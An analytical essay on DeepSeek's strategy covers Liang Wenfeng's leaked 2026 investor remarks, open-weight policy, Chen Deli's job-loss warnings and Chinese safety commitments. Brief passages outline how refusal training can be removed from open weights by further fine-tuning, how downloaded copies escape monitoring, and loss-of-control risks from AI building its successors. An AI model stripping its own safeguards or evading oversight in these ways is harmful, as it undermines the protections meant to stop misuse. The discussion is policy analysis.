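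Progress can speed up greatly without any sudden jump. Suppose DeepSeek needs twelve months to develop one version, and each version makes its researchers 20 percent faster at developing the next. The second version takes ten months, the fifth about six and the tenth a little over two. All ten take about five years, and the last few years feel very different from the first.

The example assumes that nothing else slows the researchers down. Wu points out that an AI that proposes ten times as many experiments is of limited use to a company without ten times as many chips to run them. This is a serious objection for DeepSeek, because Liang told the same investors that the company lacked chips more than anything else.

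### How far behind the United States?

Liang gave several figures for the gap with American AI, and they don't agree.

| What he was comparing | What he said |
|---|---|
| How far China is behind | 12 months; 12 to 18 months; 6 to 12 months; "two years", to put it simply; one to two years |
| When Chinese AI will be roughly level | In a year or two, or perhaps during 2026 |
| Computing power | DeepSeek uses one-twentieth as much |
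| Size of the largest models | About 800 billion active parameters in the United States, tens of billions in China |
| Chips | Four of Huawei's 950 chips do the work of one Nvidia GB300, and arrive two years later |

Liang gave all his estimates of how far China is behind in a single answer. He then said he wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three, although six months was already the low end of one of his estimates. He may have been comparing DeepSeek with different rivals, because he thought it could soon match American models of a similar size but not the largest ones. His only consistent claim was that DeepSeek was behind because it had less computing power.

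He didn't explain the one-twentieth figure, but it roughly fits his other numbers. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and the computing power needed for training grows in proportion to their number. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs one-sixteenth as much computing power as a model with 800 billion trained on the same amount of data. American companies generally don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the 800 billion is a guess.

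The figure also doesn't mean that DeepSeek is twenty times as efficient. A company that arrives a year or two later can learn from published methods and avoid other people's failed experiments. In 2024, Liang thought Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as foreign ones to get the same result.

DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in May 2026, most of them newly delivered. Liang said training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting chips for research. Huawei had promised him 16,000. He thought even the whole first funding round wouldn't be enough for such a model.

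Elsewhere he said that resources were not a problem, and that DeepSeek would definitely build AGI as long as its team stayed together. The two claims are compatible if a shortage of chips only causes delay, and Liang said that other setbacks would delay DeepSeek by half a year or a year at most. But he also said that researchers improve by running experiments, so a company with fewer chips ends up with less experienced people. If AI also speeds up research, companies with more chips can use more AI for it. Liang's own reasoning suggests that the gap could widen, and he didn't tell the investors why he expected it to shrink.

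### What happened to the bets of 2024?

Liang told investors that, of the three directions he had named in 2024, mathematics and code had done best. Chain of thought had worked especially well there, and a coding agent was now his first priority. He now saw natural language as the lowest step toward AGI.

Multimodality had been the third bet, but Liang now called it a component, like search. DeepSeek was still working on it and planned to build it into later versions of V4, its current model, because consumers wanted it. But he said that text alone was enough to show that a training method worked, even if the model couldn't do some tasks without images.

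Liang ruled out video generation and 3D, calling video a good business that had nothing to do with intelligence. He said world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, didn't matter at this stage either. DeepSeek had too few chips to pursue everything, so narrowing the list made sense whether or not he was right about intelligence. He acknowledged that other companies had different roadmaps.

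Liang gave the investors no dates for AGI, though he had given a wide range in 2024. When one asked how long AGI would take, he talked about when Chinese models and chips would catch up, and added only that AGI would at least need to be able to learn continually.

### A vision that nobody wrote down

Liang opened the meeting by saying that DeepSeek had started out with great goodwill towards the world. He said that he and his colleagues thought their work was useful to humanity, and that this mattered to them apart from money. He also admitted that other temptations had appeared once everyone saw how much money was involved.

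He said this vision held the company together, although nobody had ever written it down, and that it existed in how people worked and in their attitude to the world. The longest Chinese version adds that everyone at DeepSeek may understand the vision differently, but that they agree on the general direction.

DeepSeek had published short statements of its mission, about curiosity and inclusive AGI, so Liang must have meant something fuller. In 2023 he had defended High-Flyer's lack of a written culture, saying that rules get in the way of innovation. A small team whose members see one another every day can work well without a written culture, but DeepSeek was growing. Liang told the investors that he was already adding departments and layers of management because some work could no longer move forward without them.

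The goodwill may well be sincere, but Wu notes that outsiders can judge only its results, such as whether ordinary people can afford the models and whether anyone can trace who approved a mistake. If DeepSeek did something that a founding member thought was wrong, that person would also have no text to point to, because the vision is unwritten.

### Did anyone mention the dangers of AGI?

ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four hours. The longest Chinese version supports this. It doesn't contain the word for safety, 安全, and Liang uses the word for risk, 风险, only about business. The biggest risk he names is that his staff might leave. The closest he comes to discussing a harm caused by AI is his answer about hallucination.

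The investors share responsibility for Liang's silence on safety, because they asked about chips, revenue, data and staff but never about safety. His silence is still more significant than it was in the Waves interviews, where he was answering a journalist's questions, because he chose his own topics for much of this meeting. He had also moved from a general hope of AGI to a specific plan for AI that develops its own successors. Many researchers consider that the most dangerous stage, since a flaw in one version could pass into the next before anyone notices.

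Liang didn't say who would check a model that another model had built. He may have thought about the problem and considered it a poor subject for a fundraising call, although he did explain on the call why his staff don't work overtime.

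## Why has DeepSeek given its models away?

Liang has defended publishing DeepSeek's weights whenever he has explained the company at length, but his reasons have changed. In 2023 he mainly wanted AI to be cheap and widely available. In 2024 he talked more about talent and China's technical community. In May 2026, according to the leaked transcript, he told investors that openness was also good business.

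| Reason | May 2023 | July 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy protects a lead only briefly | Said only that nobody could quickly build a crushing lead | Yes | Saw no benefit in closed models |
| The team is the lasting advantage | Said a company's culture is hard to copy, but didn't link this to openness | Yes | Yes; called a stable team the company's only core interest |
| Openness brings respect and talent | Admired programmers who write open-source code after a tiring day | Yes | Yes; said the staff's shared vision requires it |
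| An ecosystem matters more than early profit | Not mentioned | Yes | Weaker; had few thoughts about the ecosystem |
| AI should be affordable to all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company that wants too much will lose | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

### How long does secrecy protect a lead?

In 2024 Waves asked Liang what would protect DeepSeek if it gave its inventions away. He answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. Six months later R1 came close to the best American models, which supported his point.

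But a temporary lead can still be valuable. Liang said in the same interview that Nvidia's chips contain no real secrets, yet copying them takes so much time and money that Nvidia remains well protected. The same is true of AI models, because a rival with DeepSeek's weights can skip the months of work needed to build its own model.

Liang also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by being open. This was nearly true in 2024, when the company had no consumer product and wasn't trying to build a cloud business. But by 2026 he was telling investors that AI companies would end up differing only in cost, timing and user experience. If timing matters that much, DeepSeek gives something up when it hands rivals a finished model. Liang answered that the weights alone don't help a rival much, because running a large model cheaply is hard even for a company that knows how DeepSeek does it.

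### The team, and the respect of other engineers

Liang told Waves that DeepSeek's real protection was its team, whose members gain experience with each project. Someone who downloads a model gets the result but not what the engineers learned from failed experiments. A strong team makes giving models away less risky, but it isn't a reason to do so, since a company that keeps its models secret can have an equally good team.

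Relying on its engineers also makes DeepSeek vulnerable, because rivals can hire them. Liang told investors that stock options held after the first funding round had greatly reduced the risk of staff leaving. In 2024 he had said that money was never DeepSeek's problem, but by 2026 investors' money was helping him keep the people he relied on so that DeepSeek could afford to give its models away.

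Liang thought openness would help attract good people. He said engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that giving work away earns a company respect. In ChinaTalk's translation, he calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", which is close to the Reuters version but not to the one Ma quotes. By 2026 he was telling investors that DeepSeek's vision required openness, and that openness also helped AI succeed commercially.

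The argument about respect is plausible, but it is a better reason to publish papers than to publish weights. DeepSeek's engineers could have won credit for V2's memory-saving design from the paper alone. Releasing the weights lets outsiders check that the model works as well as reported, and it brings in far more users. But a company could withhold a model it thought dangerous, publish much of the research behind it and still keep most of the respect.

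### Letting others build on the models

Waves pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. Liang said it would not, because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem, in which other companies build on DeepSeek's models.

An ecosystem built on open weights is hard to profit from, though. Rakuten could build its model on V3 without paying DeepSeek, and Wu points out that companies using DeepSeek's models may find it easy to switch to someone else's. This matters less if Liang mainly wants the technology to spread, as some evidence suggests. He told investors he was willing to help even his competitors Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and would tell them how to reproduce DeepSeek's work if they couldn't do it themselves.

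By then he had less to say about the ecosystem as a goal. According to the longest Chinese version, when an investor asked how it would develop over the next two or three years, he said he didn't have many thoughts about it. He said DeepSeek would like to support more people but lacked the time.

### Does openness make AI affordable?

Liang has been most consistent about price. When he first called for cheap models in 2023, he told Waves that large companies might tie their models to their own platforms, whereas DeepSeek's were open. In 2026 he told investors about a model that DeepSeek had priced high because it feared too much demand. The staff were unhappy, and many cheered in the company's group chat when he cut the price to a quarter of what it had been.

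Low prices and open weights are different things. A company can charge very little while keeping its weights secret, and a free model with hundreds of billions of parameters is still far too large to run on an ordinary computer. But open weights do limit what DeepSeek can charge, because if it raised its prices steeply, another company could run the same model and sell access for less. Customers therefore don't have to trust Liang's good intentions, or his successors'.

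He seems to have wanted such a limit. He told investors that a company needs a mechanism to limit its own gains, and that it probably won't succeed without one.

### Restraint as a strategy

Liang called this restraint (克制) and treated openness as one part of it. He said a traditional software company might compete for a few billion dollars a year, but AI might eventually account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and nobody would let one company keep that much. He argued that a company aiming for 5 percent of world output would lose to one content with 1 percent, which would lose to one content with 0.1 percent, and so on until a company took too little to survive.

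Competition works this way when companies sell much the same thing, because customers choose the cheaper one. But this fits poorly with Liang's hope for AI that develops its own successor. The first company to have such AI may pull ahead, and a cheaper rival would have nothing as good to offer.

Restraint also meant leaving opportunities to others. DeepSeek suddenly gained a huge number of users in early 2025, and Liang said it served them as well as it could but didn't fight to keep them or make money from them. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon. He didn't want to compete with any internet company, large or small, and he thought that not competing improved DeepSeek's chances of building AGI. Tencent's investment in DeepSeek is some evidence that he was right, since Tencent develops its own models.

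Liang claimed that DeepSeek had lost nothing by being open and generous. Wu objects that nobody can know this, because nobody can see what DeepSeek would have earned with closed models. Liang himself told investors that customers would use almost as much if DeepSeek doubled its price, so its revenue would nearly double. This is evidence against his claim, because with closed models he could raise the price without worrying that someone else would sell the same model for less. Forgoing that revenue is an odd thing to admit to investors, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said about affordability.

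### Will the best models stay open?

Liang was firmer about keeping DeepSeek's models open in 2024 than in 2026. In 2024 he told Waves flatly that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek would keep publishing models and that its strongest would probably (可能, which The Standard gives as "likely") be among them. He also said that DeepSeek publishes the same models it runs for its own customers, not weaker versions.

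36Kr's widely available English version of the Tencent edit seems to contradict this. In it, Liang defends a "decision not to open source right now" as an example of restraint. Wu noticed the same error in Tencent's text, so 36Kr's translator probably didn't introduce it. The longest Chinese version instead reads 开源这个事，其实也是一样的, or "open source is actually the same".

The rest of the passage settles the matter, because Liang calls the policy 让利 (giving up profit for the benefit of others) and says that it pleases his staff, other companies and ordinary people. A company that keeps its weights secret gives up no profit, and its competitors have little reason to be pleased.

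### How DeepSeek makes money from free models

DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek therefore earns nothing when a company runs the models on its own machines. DeepSeek's business revenue has to come from its API, where customers pay by the token to have their software send text to DeepSeek's computers and get the model's answer back.

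Customers pay DeepSeek to run models they could download for free because running the models themselves often costs more. A law firm that wants to summarize contracts would need a server full of expensive chips and someone to look after it, and the server would stand idle every night. DeepSeek can keep such a server busy with requests from many customers.

In February 2025 DeepSeek published figures that suggest how profitable this could be. It put its theoretical revenue at US$562,027 a day and its profit at 545 percent of cost. That means the cost was about US$87,000 a day and profit would be about 84 percent of revenue.

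The revenue figure is DeepSeek's calculation of what it would have received on an average day if it had charged R1's full price for every token its computers handled. ChinaTalk describes it as money that R1 earned, but DeepSeek took in less because its app and website were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and customers got a discount at quiet times. The cost figure covers only the rental value of the chips, not research, training or salaries. The figures show that DeepSeek could run its models for far less than it charged for access, but not that the company was profitable.

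Liang described similar economics to investors in 2026, saying he set prices so that a new server would pay for itself in ten months. He called this a sixfold profit because he expected an Nvidia chip to last about five years, long enough to earn six times its purchase price. When someone at the meeting said this was too much, Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices. In 2024 he had told Waves that DeepSeek's prices left only a small profit.

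The sixfold figure was also his answer to the threat from companies that run DeepSeek's models and sell access themselves. He said their costs were so much higher than DeepSeek's that they couldn't make money at its prices. A company with costs twenty times DeepSeek's could easily undercut it if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its own costs, but would lose money on every sale if DeepSeek charged only six times.

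The plan depends on DeepSeek staying better than its competitors at running its own models. Yet Liang said he wanted competitors to run them well and would help them do so, which would eventually reduce DeepSeek's advantage. He accepted that margins would fall and thought DeepSeek could live with earning three or four times its costs.

Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. He said that if technical progress stopped, selling API access could support a listed company. In the longest Chinese version of the transcript, he adds that a billion dollars a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. But the first funding round alone raised about US$7.4 billion, and Liang wanted to spend as much of it as he could on chips. As he claimed, a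 company can be open and still have a decent business, but DeepSeek's business in 2026 was much too small to pay for the computing power he wanted.

### Other explanations

A simpler explanation for DeepSeek's openness is that it was behind its competitors. A company without the best model can't charge the highest prices, so it loses less by giving its model away, and it gains users who would otherwise have ignored it. Liang applied a version of this explanation to another company, whose name is blanked out in the transcript. He told investors that it published its models as if it had been forced to, whereas DeepSeek had always wanted to. OpenAI and Mistral both moved towards closed models, so a young company's openness may not last once it has more to lose.

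DeepSeek kept publishing after R1 made it famous, which counts in Liang's favour. But it has never had a clear lead over the American companies, so nobody knows whether it would still give its models away if it did.

A company that is short of chips has another reason to publish its models' weights, because other companies can then serve the users it has no room for. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. DeepSeek was short of chips too, and Liang said he hoped others would run its models. DeepSeek gains influence when they do, but they don't pay it.

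Liang himself gives recruitment as a reason, so it hardly counts as a rival explanation. Price competition is also closer to his account than it first appears. Wu argues that open weights weaken the pricing power of all AI companies, including those with closed models, and shift competition to cheap and reliable service, where DeepSeek is strong. Liang had called the 2024 price war unintended, but by 2026 he was predicting that OpenAI would face Chinese rivals willing to take less. Liang's argument for restraint is much the same as Wu's, except that he presents it as modesty.

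Others see DeepSeek's openness as part of China's national technology effort. An article in Homeland Security Newswire calls open models a tool of Chinese statecraft. Wu Yanjun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes a more favourable view in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (2025). He sums up DeepSeek's approach as making up for weak hardware with good software, spreading the results through open source and putting the ecosystem first. He credits its cheap training methods with breaking a blockade on advanced chips.

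The idea that DeepSeek gives its models away to benefit China is partly supported by Liang's wish to see the country contribute to technology. He also told investors that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help Huawei build the software around them. But he announced the plan to publish DeepSeek's work in May 2023, when a hedge fund was paying for everything and few officials had probably heard of the company. In 2026 he told investors that the government wouldn't give him any money, although a national AI fund joined the funding round. The benefit to China may explain why the state has let DeepSeek continue, but it explains less well why Liang started.

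### Weights can't be recalled

The main safety objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. If someone discovers that a model on DeepSeek's own servers can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, DeepSeek can block such requests the same day. If the weights are public, everyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it, even if DeepSeek deletes its own copy and warns people.

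Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is stored in the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. Companies that run models for customers often add separate programs that check requests and answers, and they can ban people who misuse the service. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave those programs out, and nobody is watching for misuse.

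Supporters of openness reply that outside researchers can examine an open model thoroughly and find flaws that its developer missed. That is a real benefit, although nobody can make every user install the corrected version. Supporters also argue that publishing a model adds little danger if people can already get similar help elsewhere. This argument is good when an equally capable open model exists, but weaker when the only comparable models are closed, because their owners can still block dangerous users. DeepSeek intends to publish its strongest models, so it can't always rely on someone else having published a similar one first.

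Openness may also prevent a few companies or governments from using their control of very powerful AI to dominate everyone else. Liang came closest to this argument in his 2023 remark about monopoly, but he was talking about who could afford large models. He didn't weigh the danger of concentrated power against the danger of giving a powerful model to anyone who wants it.

The debate was well known in China. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report published on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, says that disputes over the value and risks of open-source AI had grown fiercer in recent years, and lists how to respond to its safety risks among the questions that need new answers.

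Liang didn't address the objection in either interview or in the leaked transcript. He told investors that his only concern about other people running DeepSeek's models was that they might fail to get a model working properly, or get worse results or higher costs because they had some detail wrong. He showed restraint about profits and the number of projects DeepSeek took on, but not about what it released. The company's policy of December 2026 does set conditions for publishing weights, but Liang hasn't mentioned any conditions in his reasons for openness.

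ChinaTalk thinks he assumes that AGI itself will eventually be open. If DeepSeek published a model that could develop its own successors, anyone with enough chips could retrain it for their own purposes and have it start building the next version.

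## What did Chen Deli warn of at Wuzhen in 2025?

On 7 November 2025, Chen Deli told a conference audience in Wuzhen that AI might take over most human work within ten to twenty years and disrupt the social order. This is the most direct warning on record from anyone at DeepSeek, since Liang said almost nothing about harm in his two interviews. In the same session, Chen said the company was still trying to build AGI.

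### A question about open source

The Chinese government organises the World Internet Conference every year in Wuzhen, a town near Hangzhou. The 2025 programme included a panel of six young Hangzhou technology companies that the Chinese press calls the "six little dragons". They are DeepSeek and five companies that make robots, brain-computer interfaces, spatial design software and video games. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, moderated. The other five founders came in person and Liang sent Chen in his place, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), which has the fullest English version of Chen's remarks.

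Most foreign readers learned of the remarks from a Reuters report, which the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK carried as *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Reuters wrote that Chen had been asked about DeepSeek's global success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress. If that was the whole question, Chen raised the subject of jobs himself, which makes the warning more telling than an answer to a leading question. But Reuters condensed a long panel into a few paragraphs and may have left out a follow-up question.

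### From honeymoon to upheaval

Chen divided the next twenty years into three periods and gave technology companies a different role in each. The translations agree on the periods, but the names of the roles differ among Geopolitechs, Reuters and *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

| Period | What Chen expected | Role of technology companies | What they should do |
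|---|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon" in which people use AI to solve harder problems | "Evangelists" (Geopolitechs); "preachers" (DIGITIMES) | Make AI available and useful to everyone |
| 5 to 10 years | AI begins to replace some jobs | "Whistle-blowers" (Geopolitechs); "forewarners" (DIGITIMES) | Warn society, and say which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value |
| 10 to 20 years | AI replaces most work, and the social order may become unstable | "Guardians" (Geopolitechs); "protectors" (DIGITIMES); "defender" (RTHK) | Protect human safety and help rebuild the social order |

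Chen's timetable for jobs seems to rest on a forecast about technology. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports in *烏鎮峰會邀齊「杭州6小龍」 大咖首度同台聊AI未來* (2025) that he thought the AI revolution was still in its first half, because a trained model can't keep improving itself in the real world as people do. He reasoned that technology tends to speed up, and expected researchers to solve this in another ten to twenty years, the same period in which he expected AI to take over most work. Liang named much the same obstacle six months later, when he told investors that continual learning was the next step.

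Chen also explained why he didn't expect new jobs to replace the old ones this time, as they had after earlier industrial revolutions. In Geopolitechs' version, he said that earlier inventions were tools and people supplied the intelligence, but that AI could become an intelligence in its own right and might surpass ours.

Chen's argument is good but incomplete. When tractors replaced farm labourers, many of them found work in factories and offices that tractors couldn't do. An AI that learns new jobs as quickly as people do could take those jobs too. But the conclusion also depends on AI being cheap enough and acceptable to customers. An AI that needs scarce chips may be too expensive for much ordinary work, and people may still want a human nurse or teacher even when a machine could do the job.

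### What would a company have to do?

"Whistle-blower" is a slightly misleading translation, because in English it usually means an employee who exposes their own organisation's wrongdoing. Chen was asking companies to warn workers about lawful products that the companies sell openly. DIGITIMES's "forewarner" is clumsy but closer to his meaning.

This duty is also the most specific of the three, because outsiders could check whether a company had carried it out. DeepSeek could study what customers use its models for and publish a list of the occupations that do the same work. The list would be incomplete because DeepSeek can't see how people use downloaded copies.

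The timing is also odd, because Chen assigned this duty to roughly 2030 to 2035, when, by his timeline, AI would already be replacing people. A student choosing a four-year accounting degree in 2025 would want to know sooner. Chen in effect gave a general warning years ahead of that schedule, but the published accounts of the panel don't include a list of jobs.

The role of guardian is much vaguer. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes Chen as saying that companies should be "guardians of humanity, at the very least protecting human safety", and should then help to reshape the social order. He doesn't say what people would need protection from. It could be dangerous AI or the unrest that follows mass unemployment, and a company would prepare very differently for each. AI Proem's *China’s AI ‘Six Dragons’ Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen*, a newsletter article compiled from Chinese media,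 has "guardians of social order" instead, which leaves out the danger to people.

It would be strange for a company to help reshape society after its own product caused the upheaval. If AI had taken over most work, its owners would already have enormous power over everyone else, and Chen's proposal would also give them a say in the new rules. Feng Ji, who heads the games studio Game Science, warned on the same panel that technological power might become too concentrated. Chen may only have meant that companies should pay for some of the damage or advise the government, but that isn't in any of the translations.

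### Most jobs, in ten to twenty years

Some coverage exaggerated the forecast. Mint wrote that Chen had claimed AI could wipe away all human jobs. newscontroller (2025), a blog, reposted a news story whose summary gave "the next decade" as the time frame for AI to replace most jobs, although the story itself correctly gave 10 to 20 years.

The word "all" probably comes from the Reuters version, in which AI takes over "some of the work" in five to ten years and "the rest of work" in ten to twenty. But *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPOST, has "most human work" in an otherwise nearly identical quotation. TMTPOST gives the wrong day for the panel, so it isn't an ideal source, but other versions support its wording. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Job Losses, Calls for Public Whistle-blowers* (2025), which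 retells a South China Morning Post story, quotes Chen as saying "the vast majority of human jobs".

The Chinese wording helps explain the shorter timescale. Tech Buzz China's *CHEN Deli (陈德立)* (2026), an online profile, reproduces a sentence from the Chinese outlet QbitAI in which Chen says 十年以后 ("after ten years") and 也许 ("perhaps"). If an English writer translates this as "in ten years", readers can easily take it to mean "within ten years". Chen expected only some jobs to be lost within a decade.

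He may also have meant fewer kinds of work than the headlines suggest. In AI Proem's account, the jobs that AI could mostly replace are those of knowledge workers, such as lawyers and programmers. The other versions have no such limit. The difference is large because AI would need robots, the last step on Liang's roadmap, to replace people who farm, build or cook. Zhu Qiuguo, who runs the robot maker Deep Robotics, said on the same panel that it was still an open question whether robotic hands could do long, complicated tasks.

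### Which dangers did he name?

Nearly everything Chen warned about would result from AI working as intended. He named unemployment, skills losing their value, and a society that can't adjust when people no longer work. In tech360.tv's version, he said that being freed from work "might sound good but will actually shake society to its core".

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI usually worry about two other things. One is misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. The other is loss of control, in which an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend and can't be stopped. No published account quotes Chen on either. Those accounts report only part of what he said, so he could have mentioned these risks briefly, but journalists looking for alarming quotations would hardly have left out a DeepSeek researcher's fear of losing control of AI.

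Chen came close to discussing loss of control. Researchers fear losing control of an AI that is an independent intelligence and surpasses people, but Chen used that idea only to argue that people would run out of jobs. This is more surprising because alignment is one of his research subjects, according to Tech Buzz China. At an AI company, though, alignment often just means training a model to give answers that people like, so this doesn't show that he had studied loss of control.

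A developer has much less control over job losses than over misuse or loss of control. If AI does its job perfectly and puts a million clerks out of work, no safety test will find a fault in the model. The remedies are retraining, taxes and benefits, which are mostly up to governments. A developer can address the other two risks by testing a model and deciding not to release it. Chen therefore gave DeepSeek duties towards society but, on the published evidence, proposed no limits on what it should build.

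### Warning about AI while building it

Chen called himself "extremely positive about the technology", according to Reuters, but took a negative view of what it could do to society. He feared for jobs because he expected researchers to solve the technical problems.

His warning is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's work. Chen said that AGI had been the company's fundamental goal from the beginning, and that calling the dangers serious was not alarmist. According to DIGITIMES, he defended the work by saying that AI was unlikely to slow down because "everyone is trying to profit from it". If DeepSeek stopped, its rivals would carry on, and the world would lose a developer of cheap, open models without gaining much time.

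One company can reasonably believe this, but every company can use the same excuse, and if they all do, they create the race that each of them calls unavoidable. The argument also fits DeepSeek less well than most companies. Liang says he puts AGI ahead of profit, so the profit motive can't explain why his company keeps going. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, which speeds up its competitors as well as itself.

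A company that can't safely drop out of a race on its own could still support an agreement to slow everyone down. In October 2025, Zhang Peng, the head of DeepSeek's Chinese rival Zhipu, signed an open letter with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to tech360.tv, the letter called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Chen's point about profit shows why such an agreement would be hard to reach, but it isn't an argument against trying.

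A better defence of Chen is that automation itself isn't the harm. If machines did most of the work and everyone received a fair share of what they produced, many people would be glad to stop working. The danger would then lie in a society that still distributes income and status through jobs, so a person could consistently want AGI and fear how badly people will prepare for it. But governments need years to change a tax system or a pension scheme, and a company that brings AGI closer leaves them less time to do it.

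Chen also said that replacing the vast majority of jobs could even be called "the mark of success" for the AI revolution, which makes his attitude harder to read. He may have meant that AI won't have proved as important as people claim until it can do most of their work. DIGITIMES's translation, which calls job replacement the "measure" of success, supports this reading. If he meant that job replacement was a goal, DeepSeek would be working towards an event that he expected to shake society.

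### Was he speaking for DeepSeek?

Chen represented DeepSeek on the panel, while the other companies sent their founders, so DeepSeek must have trusted him to explain its goals. He spoke for the company as "we". Science and Technology Daily's *Wuzhen Summit Highlights Open Source, Global Collaboration* (2025) quotes him as saying "We practice the concept of a community with a shared future in cyberspace", which repeats an official Chinese slogan. He added that feedback from developers around the world had become a core competitive advantage.

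In Reuters' report, Chen switched to "I" when he turned to AI's effect on society. This suggests that openness and AGI were company positions and the pessimism was his own. The evidence is weak, though, because Chinese speakers often leave pronouns out and translators have to supply them. Gizmodo, by contrast, went too far in attributing his views to DeepSeek's leadership.

DeepSeek seems to have tolerated Chen's forecast without adopting it. He kept speaking publicly about its work, and by April 2026 the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *Bí ẩn DeepSeek* was describing him as the company's rare public face. When DeepSeek released V4 that month, he wrote on X that it had taken 484 days of work, and he repeated the company's commitment to long-term thinking and open source for everyone. CafeF mentions no warning in that post. His remarks at Wuzhen didn't commit DeepSeek to publishing a list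 of threatened jobs or to protecting anyone.

### A year later, the opponent is time

In 2026 DeepSeek sent a different employee to Wuzhen, a research engineer named Gao Xi. On 3 November Gao joined a panel on open-source AI with John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance, and representatives of Alibaba and the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Wang Jian moderated again, and this time he asked directly about safety.

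He first asked why DeepSeek gives its best models away, and Gao answered that it was for the sake of AGI. Jia (2026), in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, quotes him as saying that if AGI was more than ten years away, he would like it to come in one year, and if it was one year away, he would like it tomorrow. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026), he said that the opponent in AI competition was "the passing time", not other developers. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers.

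Gao thought that a company that delays its competitors also delays AGI, Zhu (2026) reports in *三问AI开放共生*. In United Daily News's *AI開源助攻AGI發展？* (2026), he adds that it isn't very important which company reaches AGI, as long as more people benefit soon. According to Guangming's *高熙：人工智能的竞赛中，真正的对手是时间* (2026), he called open source an unselfish act done for selfish reasons, because the people who share their work also benefit from AGI.

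Zhejiang Online's *全球开源领军者的“中国之约”* (2026) reports Gao's best argument, the example of a cancer treatment that AGI might discover. If AGI comes a year late, people die who could have lived. Anyone who wants to slow AI down should take those deaths into account. But the example leaves out what might go wrong if AGI comes early. Under Chen's schedule, society had about ten years before AI took over most work, and companies would spend half that time warning people which jobs would go. If Gao got his wish, society would have a year at most.

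Gao named dangers that don't appear in the accounts of Chen's panel. Jia reports that Gao spoke of malicious misuse by people and of risks from AI itself, which he didn't specify, and said that nobody could avoid these dangers completely. Gao also pointed out that closed models are risky, which is true but doesn't answer the objection that open models add further risks. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, was more direct and conceded the main safety objections to open weights, including that nobody can recall them.

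According to Zhejiang Online, Gao said that DeepSeek's team was looking for ways to make open models safer by analysing them and limiting what they can do, and would keep sharing its results. In Jia's account, he said that many AI companies already use these methods. In both accounts he was talking about restricting a model before release, which goes further than anything in the published versions of Chen's remarks. Liu gave a reason to doubt that such limits would last. While criticising a proposal to restrict access to models according to their capability, he warned that developers may be underestimating today's models, because better training methods could bring out hidden abilities years after release.

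## What had the company itself published about safety before December 2026?

In December 2024 DeepSeek joined sixteen other Chinese companies in promising to test AI models for danger before releasing them. In September 2025 it published detailed safety results for one model, R1, which showed that the version anyone can download was far less safe than the one on DeepSeek's own website. The documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any safety tests.

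### Did DeepSeek sign the 2024 commitments?

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published the promises as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An English copy lists 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It doesn't name DeepSeek, but it includes a "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd."

This is almost certainly DeepSeek. Its Chinese name, 深度求索, means something like "deep quest", and a January 2025 profile by the research firm Exovera gives its registered name as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company. The two names match except for the city, and DeepSeek also has offices in Beijing. The same list calls the start-up 01.AI "Zero One Everything", a literal translation of its Chinese name. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie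 Endowment, Singer (2025) states that DeepSeek signed.

The signatories made six promises:

1. To put someone in charge of safety and manage risks throughout a model's life.
2. To have red teams, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test it before each release or update.
3. To protect training data and users' data.
4. To secure the computers and software that run their models.
5. To tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
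6. To research the dangers of newer systems such as agents and robots.

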